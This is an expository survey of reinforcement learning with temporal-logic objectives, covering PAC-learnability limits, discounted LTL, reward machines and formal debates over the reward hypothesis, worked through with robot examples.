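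Conversely, a finitary formula has an automaton that accepts or rejects within H steps. Giving a reward of 1 when it accepts turns the task into maximising total reward over H steps, for which PAC algorithms exist. The paper's bound on the number of samples contains terms in H³ and H⁴, and the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Replacing "within 20 steps" with "within 2,000 steps" keeps the objective learnable but multiplies the H³ term by a million, before accounting for the larger automaton.

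### How existing algorithms behave

Yang, Littman and Carbin tested whether the number of samples that existing algorithms need depends on p. They combined three standard learning methods with five ways of deriving rewards from LTL, taken from the work of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, and ran each of the 15 resulting algorithms on two reachability problems.

The first problem was the environment with two exits, tested with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. The second was a grid in which a move fails with probability p and some cells trap the agent for good. Its values of p ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, and its sample sizes from 3,540 to 90,000, or to 150,000 for algorithms that hadn't converged by then. For each algorithm and problem, the researchers tested 105 combinations of p and sample size. They repeated the training for each combination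 until their estimate of the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best had a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

For each p, this probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. In the first problem, smaller values of p required more samples to reach a probability of 0.9. The paper calls this growth exponential, whereas its proven minimum grows only like 1/p. The two descriptions are compatible if "exponential" refers to growth in the number of steps in the experiment, since each step divides p by about 3.2.

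The results show that, in practice, a user who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies, and so can't tell when to stop training. Both problems are small, though, and no experiment could confirm that every possible algorithm fails.

### Weaker guarantees

Yang, Littman and Carbin sort the remaining options by which part of the PAC requirement they give up. A designer can restrict the objective to finitary formulas. An algorithm can return whatever accuracy it has reached within a time limit, though this may provide no guarantee. Or the designer can supply information about the environment, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability. For example, if p is known to be at least 0.01 in the environments with two exits, a few hundred samples are enough.

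Knowing only which transitions are possible isn't always enough. It would be enough in both examples above, because the learner could see which room has no route to a breakdown and which action leads to h. But suppose both actions can lead to either exit. In one environment, action 1 leads to h with probability 0.9p and to the dead end with probability 0.1p, and action 2 has these probabilities reversed. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The same transitions are possible in both environments, so the learner still has to wait for exits that may be arbitrarily rare.

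The last option is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin conjecture that the approximations with ζ or with two discount factors are PAC-learnable if one treats them as the objectives, at fixed parameter values. The conjecture is correct for two discount factors below 1, because that scheme amounts to ordinary discounting in a modified environment. It is false for the stopping construction with ζ and no further discounting. In the environments with two exits, a run that reaches h takes accepting transitions forever, so it is certain to end in success whatever ζ is. The new objective therefore has the same value as "eventually h" under every policy, and the same lower bound applies.

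### Learning in the limit

Even if no bound can exist, a learner might still find an optimal policy at some unpredictable time. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm converges to the best probability for all LTL objectives. Le and colleagues answered the question with a simple procedure for limit-average reward, which their translation extends to every omega-regular objective.

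In round k, the procedure runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The algorithm returns a memoryless policy. With probability one, there is a round after which every policy it returns is optimal for limit-average reward.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that, with probability one, only finitely many rounds fail, because the expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64.

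The second part shows that in late enough successful rounds, a policy that is nearly optimal for discounted reward is also optimal on average. This relies on Blackwell optimality, and the reason is easy to see for deterministic memoryless policies, of which there are finitely many. At γ = 1 − 1/k, such a policy's discounted value is about k times its long-run average, plus a term that stays bounded as k grows. If its average is below the best by Δ, its discounted value falls short by about Δk. This eventually exceeds the permitted error of 1/k, so the algorithm can no longer return that policy.

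Exact optimality requires the returned policies to be deterministic. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and another to a reward of 0 forever. If the policy returned in round k takes the wrong action with probability 1/k², it loses at most 1/k, so it is accurate enough in every round without ever being exactly optimal. The average reward still converges to the best possible average.

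How long the procedure takes to start returning the right policy depends on the unknown probabilities. In the earlier example, the robot chooses between a quick route that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a slow one that is certain to succeed. With the two-state machine for reachability, if the robot on the slow route has a 0.01 chance of arriving at each step, the procedure returns the quick route until about round 900 and then switches to the slow one. If the chance is 0.0001, it switches at about round 90,000.

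Later rounds also need more samples. In round 1,000, values can be as high as 1,000 and the algorithm has to determine them to within 0.001, with a failure probability of one in a million. Le and colleagues suggest reusing the estimated transition probabilities from earlier rounds, which would save samples. They give no finite-time guarantee, and the PAC impossibility results show that no uniform one exists.

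### Discounted LTL

The alternative is to discount the requirement itself, so that the reward no longer has to approximate anything. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues study a logic, adapted from earlier work by Shaull Almagor, Orna Kupferman and Udi Boker, that has the same formulas as LTL but gives every temporal operator a discount factor λ below 1. Each run gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of either satisfying or violating the formula, and a policy's score is the expected value.

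- "Eventually b" has the value λⁿ if b first holds at step n, and 0 if b never holds.
- "Always b" has the value 1 − λⁿ if b first fails at step n, and 1 if b never fails.

With λ = 0.99, reaching the charger at step 10 has a value of about 0.90, at step 100 about 0.37, and at step 1,000 almost 0. A robot that stays safe for 100 steps and then breaks down scores about 0.63, and one that lasts 1,000 steps scores 0.99996. Negation turns a value v into 1 − v, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.

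These values make safety robust, because a mistake lowers the score substantially only when it is easy to detect. Alur, Bastani and colleagues describe a safe state with two actions, one harmless and one that leaves the state with probability δ at each step. The learner doesn't know which is which. Under ordinary safety, the wrong action scores 0 and the right one 1, however small δ is. Under discounted safety with λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the wrong action still scores about 0.99. With δ = 0.01 it scores only about 0.5, but then it causes a failure about once in 100 tries, which a learner soon notices.

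The same idea gives a PAC algorithm for every discounted LTL formula. If two runs agree for long enough, their values differ by at most ε. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, about 460 steps are enough. The algorithm can therefore treat the task as one that ends after this many steps, record all the labels, and give the formula's value as the reward at the end. The resulting bound on the number of samples doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but it can be far too large for the algorithm to be practical. Even with a single proposition, 460 steps allow about 10¹³⁸ different label sequences.

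### One discount factor and a reward machine

If every operator in a formula has the same discount factor λ, some finite reward machine has a discounted reward equal to the formula's value on every run. An ordinary algorithm for discounted reward can then learn the objective. The machine expresses only the discounted formula, but it does so in the strictest of the four senses of "express", exact value.

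For "eventually b", the two-state reachability machine works if its reward per step after the first b is 1 − λ instead of 1. A run that first reaches b at step n then earns λⁿ, the value of the discounted formula, so the loss of value with delay is now part of the objective.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues build the machine for a longer formula from the machines for its parts. All rewards lie between 0 and 1 − λ, so the discounted total is at most 1. To negate a formula, they replace each reward c in its machine with 1 − λ − c.

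The case of "or" is harder, because the combined machine has to earn the larger of two totals before it is clear which will be larger. It runs the machines for both parts and stores the first one's lead over the second, divided by λⁿ after n steps. Neither machine can earn more than λⁿ in total from step n on, so once the stored lead reaches 1 in either direction, the machine that is behind can no longer overtake. The combined machine then drops that machine and follows the other.

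The stored lead is a real number, but it takes only finitely many values, so the machine needs only finitely many internal states. Each part eventually earns either 0 at every step or 1 − λ at every step. If both then earn the same, a lead of zero stays at zero and any other lead grows, because the machine divides by λ at each step. If only one earns 1 − λ, the lead shifts towards that part at every step, even if that part was behind at first. A lead that changes in either of these ways reaches 1 in one direction or the other after finitely many steps.

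The combined machine can still need a lot of memory. Consider the formula "always b, and eventually not b". If b holds for k steps and then fails, the value is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The best policy makes these equal, so it has to count the steps for which it keeps b true, about 69 at λ = 0.99 and about 693 at λ = 0.999. In ordinary LTL this formula is a contradiction and every policy scores 0, but with discounting the best policy scores about 1/2. A designer who writes contradictory requirements by mistake therefore gets a compromise instead of a score of 0 that would reveal the error.

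### Several discount factors and unlimited memory

With different discount factors in one formula, there may be no optimal policy with finite memory. In the example by Alur, Bastani and colleagues, the robot first spends a random number of steps j in a waiting room. It then enters a workshop, stays there for as many steps k as it chooses, and finally goes home for good. The formula asks for a long stay in the workshop, beginning soon, and for getting home soon. Its value is the smaller of

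λ₁ʲ(1 − λ₂ᵏ) and λ₂ʲ⁺ᵏ, with λ₁ smaller than λ₂.

A longer stay raises the first number and lowers the second, so the best k makes them nearly equal. For λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best stay depends on the wait as follows.

| Steps in the waiting room | Best number of steps in the workshop |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 74 |
| 10 | about 127 |
| 50 | about 475 |
| 100 | about 948 |

The wait can be arbitrarily long, so the robot needs an unlimited counter to act optimally. Ordinary LTL objectives always have optimal finite-memory policies in a finite environment, so discounting increases the memory an optimal policy can need. Limiting the robot to finite memory loses little in practice, because for any ε > 0 some finite-memory policy comes within ε of the best value. After a wait of 100 steps, even the best stay is worth less than 0.0001. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can compute an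 optimal policy for formulas of this kind when the environment is known.

### "Soon" instead of "eventually"

An obvious objection to discounted LTL is that it changes the objective. A designer who writes "eventually" may not care when the robot arrives. At λ = 0.99, the quick route with a 0.9 chance of success is worth 0.9 and the slow but certain route about 0.5, just as under discounted reward. The robot therefore takes the riskier route, which is optimal under discounted LTL.

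Discounting changes recurrence even more. The discounted value of "b infinitely often" is 1 minus the largest penalty for any gap between b's. The penalty for a gap of m steps that begins at step n is λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), so earlier and longer gaps are penalized more. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.99, the patrol robot's options have these values.

| Behaviour | Probability of recurrence | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
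| Steady loop, recharge every 10 steps | 1 | about 0.91 |
| Risky route | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steady loop, recharge every 20 steps | 1 | about 0.83 |
| Recharge at each of the first 500 steps, then never again | 0 | about 0.99 |

The steady ten-step loop narrowly beats the risky route, as it should, but a 20-step loop doesn't. A robot that is certain to violate recurrence gets the highest value. An optimal policy for the discounted formula may therefore be one the designer meant to exclude.

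Defenders of discounting can reply that no bounded amount of experience could have shown that the original requirement was met. A learner that has seen 10,000 steps without a breakdown can't distinguish a robot that will run for ever from one that breaks down once in a million steps, although their probabilities of recurrence are 1 and 0. The learner can produce a policy for either recurrence or the discounted formula, but it can bound how far that policy is from the best only for the discounted formula.

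The reply is sound for a learner that knows nothing about the transition probabilities. It is much weaker when the designer knows a lower bound on them or can give a model of the environment to a model checker. A guarantee for the discounted formula is also not a guarantee for the original. In the example with two actions, a policy that is certain to fail eventually scores 0.99 for discounted safety. Such a score rules out only a substantial chance of early failure.

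The PAC results also permit a third choice, a finitary requirement such as "recharge at least once in every 20 steps, for the first 2,000 steps". Such a requirement is still either met or not, and its deadline is explicit, but it treats a robot that misses the deadline by one step like one that never recharges. Logics that evaluate LTL formulas on runs of a fixed length lose more distinctions. Discounted LTL distinguishes "b infinitely often" from "from some point on, always b", but on a fixed-length run, as Alur, Bastani and colleagues note, both mean that b holds at the last step.

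A designer who accepts the discounted version still has to choose λ, and can use the robot's expected service life as a guide. If the robot has to work for 10,000 steps, λ = 0.99 is too low, because a breakdown at step 500 lowers the value of "always safe" by less than 0.01. With λ = 0.9999, the same breakdown reduces the value to about 0.05. However, it then takes about 46,000 steps of a run to determine its value to within 0.01, instead of 460.

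## What the results show about the reward hypothesis

A designer who discounts a requirement changes the goal so that reward can express it, but if the reward hypothesis is right, no goal should need changing. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number that the agent receives. McGill's *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides, traces the wording to a 2004 web page by Sutton and a 2017 online lecture by Michael Littman. Bowling and colleagues credit both men in their conference slides.

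Bowling and colleagues give the most careful formal defence of the reward hypothesis, though they describe their work as neither confirming nor refuting it. They turn each phrase of the hypothesis into a definition and then prove exactly which goals it holds for.

### Goals as preferences over finite histories

A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of one observation and one action. The paper makes four assumptions:

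1. A goal is a preference between probability distributions over finite histories.
2. A designer weakly prefers one policy to another if there is a step N such that, for every n from N on, she weakly prefers the n-step histories that the first policy produces.
3. Each transition t has a reward r(t) and its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, both inclusive. A policy is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its expected running sum is at least as large. In this sum, the discounts of all earlier transitions multiply each reward.
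4. The reward hypothesis says that for every goal, some choice of r and γ ranks policies as the goal does.

The last assumption is strict because it requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, whereas an optimality-preserving translation only has to be correct about the best policies.

### The five axioms

Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) developed.

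- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy can't be compared at all violates this.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers the steady patrol route to the risky one, and the risky one to standing still, also prefers the steady route to standing still.
- Independence: mixing the same alternative into both options doesn't change the preference. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
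- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who puts recurrence strictly ahead of work output violates this. Suppose A and B both guarantee recharging for ever, A with more work done, and C never recharges. Any mixture with some chance of C is worse than B, and A alone is better than B.

A preference satisfies these four axioms exactly when there is a utility u for histories such that the designer always prefers the option with higher expected utility. The reward for each transition can then be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward can require the entire history.

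The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. Write tA for the history A with the transition t placed in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Placing the same transition t before two histories may shrink the difference between their utilities, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone. The paper states this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. When γ(t) = 1, each lottery gives the two histories equal chances and places t before one of them, and the designer doesn't care which one.

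The coffee robot violates the fifth axiom. Let A be "walk to the office" and B be "stay put". The designer is indifferent between A and B when the robot has no coffee, but prefers A when "pick up coffee" comes first. The left side of the equation is then positive and the right side is zero for any value of γ(t).

The paper's main theorem says that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with a transition-dependent discount expresses it. The proof is short. Take B to be the empty history, give it utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The axiom becomes

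u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

and applying this repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. In the other direction, if u has this form, then u(tA) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A, which is the fifth axiom again.

### One comparison for three criteria

The third assumption covers the usual readings of "cumulative sum" by varying γ(t). A constant γ below 1 gives discounted reward. A transition with γ(t) = 0 ends the count, as at the end of an episode. With γ(t) = 1 everywhere, the running sum may grow without limit, but policies can still be compared by which has the larger sum from some step on. Bowling and colleagues prove that this comparison always favours the policy with the higher long-run average, provided both averages exist. For example, if the patrol robot receives a reward of 1 per recharge, the risky route is ahead by about 0.8n after n steps, although both totals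 are infinite.

Comparing policies by their running sums of reward is finer than comparing their limit averages. If one policy earns 3 more at the start and both earn the same from then on, the running sums rank the first policy higher, while the limit averages are equal. Comparing running sums can also fail to rank two policies. Suppose one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Their running sums are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, so the lead changes at every step. Being able to rank every pair of histories therefore doesn't guarantee being able to rank every pair of policies.

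A variable discount can also replace some memory, such as the single bit that the two-state reward machine stored. For reachability, every b earns 1 and has γ(t) = 0, while every other transition earns 0 and has γ(t) = 1. The first b then earns 1 and cancels all later rewards, so the expected sum tends to the probability of reaching b. Safety works the same way, with −1 at the first failure.

### Recurrence satisfies the axioms but gets no reward

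Bowling and colleagues don't test recurrence or persistence. Their definitions make it possible to test both, but the results are inferred from the paper, not proved in it.

Suppose first that outcomes were infinite runs, with a utility of 1 if b recurs and 0 if it doesn't. Expected utility is then the probability of recurrence, so the four vNM axioms hold. The fifth holds as well, with γ(t) = 1, because one extra step at the front never changes whether b recurs. But the reward for any transition t is then

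r(t) = u(tA) − u(A) = 0.

The discount γ(t) must be 1, because r(t) has to equal (1 − γ(t))u(A) both when u(A) is 0 and when it is 1. Recurrence thus satisfies every axiom, but the only reward that fits the equation is zero at every step, which makes all policies equally good. The same is true of persistence and of every other objective that doesn't depend on any finite beginning of a run.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only finite histories. For a finite history, applying the equation repeatedly eventually reaches the empty history, so the rewards along the way add up to the utility. On an infinite run the process never ends, and the utility need not appear in any reward. The theorem therefore needs the first assumption's restriction to finite histories.

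### What finite histories can register

A preference over finite histories can reflect recurrence, even though no finite history determines whether b holds infinitely often. For example, a history can be given a utility of 1 if b holds somewhere in its latter half, and 0 otherwise. On the steady patrol route, the latter half of any history of 20 steps or more contains a recharge, so the utility is 1. On the risky route, the expected utility is 0.9. The designer therefore correctly prefers the steady route from step 20 on.

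This works for any two finite-memory policies in a finite environment if their probabilities of recurrence differ. Under such a policy, b either eventually stops occurring or keeps recurring, with gaps that are very unlikely to fill half of a long history. Expected utility therefore tends to the probability of recurrence as the history grows. For persistence, the utility is 1 if b holds throughout the latter half of the history.

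The preference satisfies the vNM axioms because it ranks distributions by expected utility, but it violates the fifth axiom. The histories "b, then no b" and "no b, then no b" both have utility 0 because neither has a b in its latter half. If a step without b is added to the front of each, and the middle step of three counts as part of the latter half, the first history has utility 1 and the second still has 0. No Markov reward can express this preference, and a finite reward machine can't keep track of the midpoint of a history that keeps getting longer.

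If policies may use unlimited memory, as Bowling and colleagues allow, no preference over finite histories can express recurrence. Suppose a preference satisfied the vNM axioms and, under the second assumption, always ranked a policy with a higher probability of recurrence strictly above one with a lower probability. Take an environment in which the agent decides at each step whether b holds. Let Aₙ be the utility of n steps in which b always holds, and Nₙ the utility of n steps in which b never holds.

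1. "Always b" has to beat "never b", so Aₙ is at least Nₙ from some step on, and greater at infinitely many steps.
2. Take any run with only finitely many b's. A policy that chooses "always b" with probability 0.1 and "never b" otherwise has a higher probability of recurrence. So from some step on, the utility of the run is at most Nₙ + 0.1(Aₙ − Nₙ).
3. Build a new run. Let b fail until the utility is within this bound at a step where Aₙ is greater than Nₙ, then let b hold once, and repeat for ever. Each wait ends, because otherwise the run would contain only finitely many b's and step 2 would apply.
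4. The new run contains infinitely many b's, so it has to beat a coin toss between "always b" and "never b". Its utility must therefore stay at or above Nₙ + 0.5(Aₙ − Nₙ) from some step on. But by construction it falls to Nₙ + 0.1(Aₙ − Nₙ) or lower at infinitely many steps where the gap is positive, which is a contradiction.

The same proof works for persistence if we swap b and not-b and reverse the preference. The proof does not use rewards, so the result holds for any reward function and any memory.

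The second assumption fails because it requires a comparison to hold at every step from some point on, while the run in the proof looks bad at infinitely many steps. A designer could keep the finite histories but use another rule for passing to the limit. For example, the designer could give a history a utility of 1 if b holds at its last step and 0 otherwise, then score each infinite run by the highest utility that occurs infinitely often. The score is 1 exactly when b holds infinitely often, so its expected value is the probability that this happens.

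Bowling and colleagues present their rule as one simple option and cite alternatives. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) likewise treat the first two assumptions as one choice among many for what a goal means. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) start from infinite runs, which can represent finite ones, whereas finite runs can't represent infinite ones. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) connects the two by evaluating a finite stretch of behaviour as its rewards plus an estimate of the value of what follows.

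### Which sum, and which policies

Whether the reward hypothesis holds depends on what counts as a cumulative sum. Abel and colleagues (2021) used a particular discount factor and rewards that depend on the environment's states and actions. Under that definition, the hypothesis fails for recurrence because no discounted reward preserves optimality for all transition probabilities.

The reward hypothesis can hold in a single known environment, but only in a weak sense. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic memoryless policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal, and they consider this notion of expressing a task too easy to be interesting. "Recharge infinitely often" always has an optimal policy of this kind. "Visit charger c infinitely often and charger d infinitely often" may not, because a robot at a hub between the two chargers has to alternate between them.

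Le and colleagues translate every omega-regular objective into limit-average reward, using a finite reward machine. The table shows which readings of the hypothesis hold for all omega-regular objectives when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities.

| Reading of "cumulative sum" | Correct best policies? | Correct ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount, reward on environment states | no | no |
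| Fixed discount, any memory | no | no |
| Limit-average, reward on environment states | no | no |
| Limit-average, finite reward machine | yes | no |

The only positive result also holds under Bowling and colleagues' way of comparing running sums. With the rewards from Le and colleagues' machine and every γ(t) set to 1, a policy that is at least as good as every other must also have the best average, because otherwise its running sum would keep falling behind that of a policy with the best average. Such a policy is therefore optimal for the objective, but it need not exist, as the two policies with alternating leads show.

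The last column matters to Skalse and Abate, who want a reward to rank all policies correctly because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The limit average fails this test. Under it, Le and colleagues' machine ranks the robot that parks for one step in every round below a robot on the risky route, although only the robot that parks is certain to keep recharging for ever.

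No other finite machine can fix this in every environment, because b's can become ever rarer. But a learner that comes close to the best average avoids the problem, because the translation ensures that a policy nearly optimal for the average reward is also nearly optimal for the original objective.

Skalse and Abate also ask whether one reward works in all environments. They study requirements about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", which can't be expressed in LTL. For each known environment, some reward ranks policies the same way as such a requirement, but except in trivial cases no single reward does so in every environment. They argue that a reward that depends on detailed knowledge of the environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning. By this standard, a penalty, a ζ or a γ is not a solution if someone has to tune it to unknown probabilities.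 Le and colleagues' machine does better because the designer needs only the states, actions and labels.

Researchers disagree about whether the reward hypothesis still covers the limit average. Bowling and colleagues include it. Abel and Ho list average reward and temporal logic as separate languages for goals, each more expressive than Markov reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan name average reward and logical goals among the objectives that researchers should consider alongside classical reward maximisation. David Abel is an author of all three papers, so the disagreement looks more like one of terminology than of substance. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also defines discounted reward, limit-average reward, reward machines and LTL as separate formalisms, each with its own way of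 ordering policies.

Sutton's wording doesn't mention discounting, so there seems to be little reason to treat a fixed discount as the official reading. But limit-average reward doesn't strictly fit the wording either, because an average isn't a sum. The best argument for including it is that comparing running sums of reward correctly ranks policies with different averages, without dividing by the number of steps.

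### Does the memory do the specifying?

Critics can object that the reward contributes almost nothing in Le and colleagues' translation, because it is always 0 or 1 and the machine's internal state determines which. The automaton encodes the objective, and the reward only indicates whether the agent is following an approved way of meeting it. If the designer can add whatever state they like, the hypothesis becomes nearly empty. Bowling and colleagues make this point when they note that the four vNM axioms are enough if rewards can depend on the whole history.

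*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further by proposing to drop the reward function. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long tasks with sparse rewards, such as the video game Zelda, and argues that maximising reward makes plans hard to interpret. It also finds task automata too restrictive, because their dynamics never change, unlike those of hunger or fatigue. Its objections to reward concern planning at scale, so they don't show that reward with memory fails to express a temporal objective.

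Defenders reply that an agent's state is always a modelling choice, and that it can reasonably include whether the robot is carrying coffee. Bowling and colleagues allow for this in a version of their theorem in which the goals belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. Her observations can include the state of a finite machine, and the axioms then apply to the enlarged transitions. Once "coffee in hand" is part of the transition, walking to the office with coffee and without it are different histories, and the violation of the fifth axiom disappears.

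Some recent work supports this reply. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from axioms for preferences that depend on the full history, and bases its state reduction on the resulting representation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) builds on the theorem of Bowling and colleagues by adding a running "stock" to the state. As Abel and Ho explain, the enlarged state allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions whether reward captures every goal, but also points out that standard models assume a ground-truth state space that the agent's states approximate. The charge that memory is smuggled in relies on a similar assumption, since it requires a "real" state to which the designer has added memory.

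The defence is strongest when the memory is finite, because the hypothesis can then still fail. Suppose a robot receives a random number of parcels, with no upper limit, and has to put away exactly that many with no record of the number to consult. The robot needs an unlimited counter. But a limit-average reward from a finite machine in a finite environment always has an optimal policy with finite memory, which can count only up to some fixed number. So no finite machine can express this goal, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

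Even so, the critics are right that the goal is defined before the reward. Abel and colleagues (2021) distinguish defining a task from conveying it to a learner, and they treat reward only as a way to convey it. Abel and Ho similarly treat rewards as the form of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning. In both accounts, an LTL formula can define the task and a reward machine can convey it. Omega-regular objectives satisfy the hypothesis if "well thought of" means only that a reward exists whose maximisers behave as required. But if it means that a designer should formulate the goal as a reward from the start, the translation is evidence against the hypothesis, because the designer must first write the formula or automaton to be translated.

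### Objections that memory can't answer

Enlarging the state can repair a violation of the fifth axiom, which concerns how the past affects later preferences, but not a violation of the vNM axioms. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that the goals of living things violate the vNM axioms. They concede that the theorem allows an organism to have several drives whose weights depend on context, because the state can record the context.

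Their first objection is to completeness. Organisms in different ecological niches can't be ranked on a common scale, so an evolutionary process that keeps producing more niches has no complete ranking to maximise. This argument concerns what evolution aims at, if anything, and doesn't apply to a designer who wants a robot to recharge for ever.

The second objection, to the independence axiom, is more relevant. Suppose a robot should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected risk of breakdown at or below 0.1.

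| Option | Earnings | Risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 1 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The fast option exceeds the risk limit, so the designer prefers the slow one. Mixing each option half and half with idling reverses this preference, because the fast mixture earns 5 at a risk of 0.1, which is allowed, while the slow mixture earns 0.5. The best policy here also has to be random, whereas maximising expected reward in a finite environment never requires randomness.

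A plain temporal objective doesn't cause this problem, because its score is a probability, and the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. But designers often combine temporal objectives with other goals. "Do as much work as possible, subject to recharging for ever with probability at least 0.95" has the same structure as the robot's risk limit and can violate independence in the same way. Putting recurrence first and ordinary reward second violates continuity instead, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a separate set of axioms for such priorities. In both cases, the temporal requirement alone can be translated exactly into limit-average reward, but no single scalar reward expresses the combined preference in general, even with unlimited memory.
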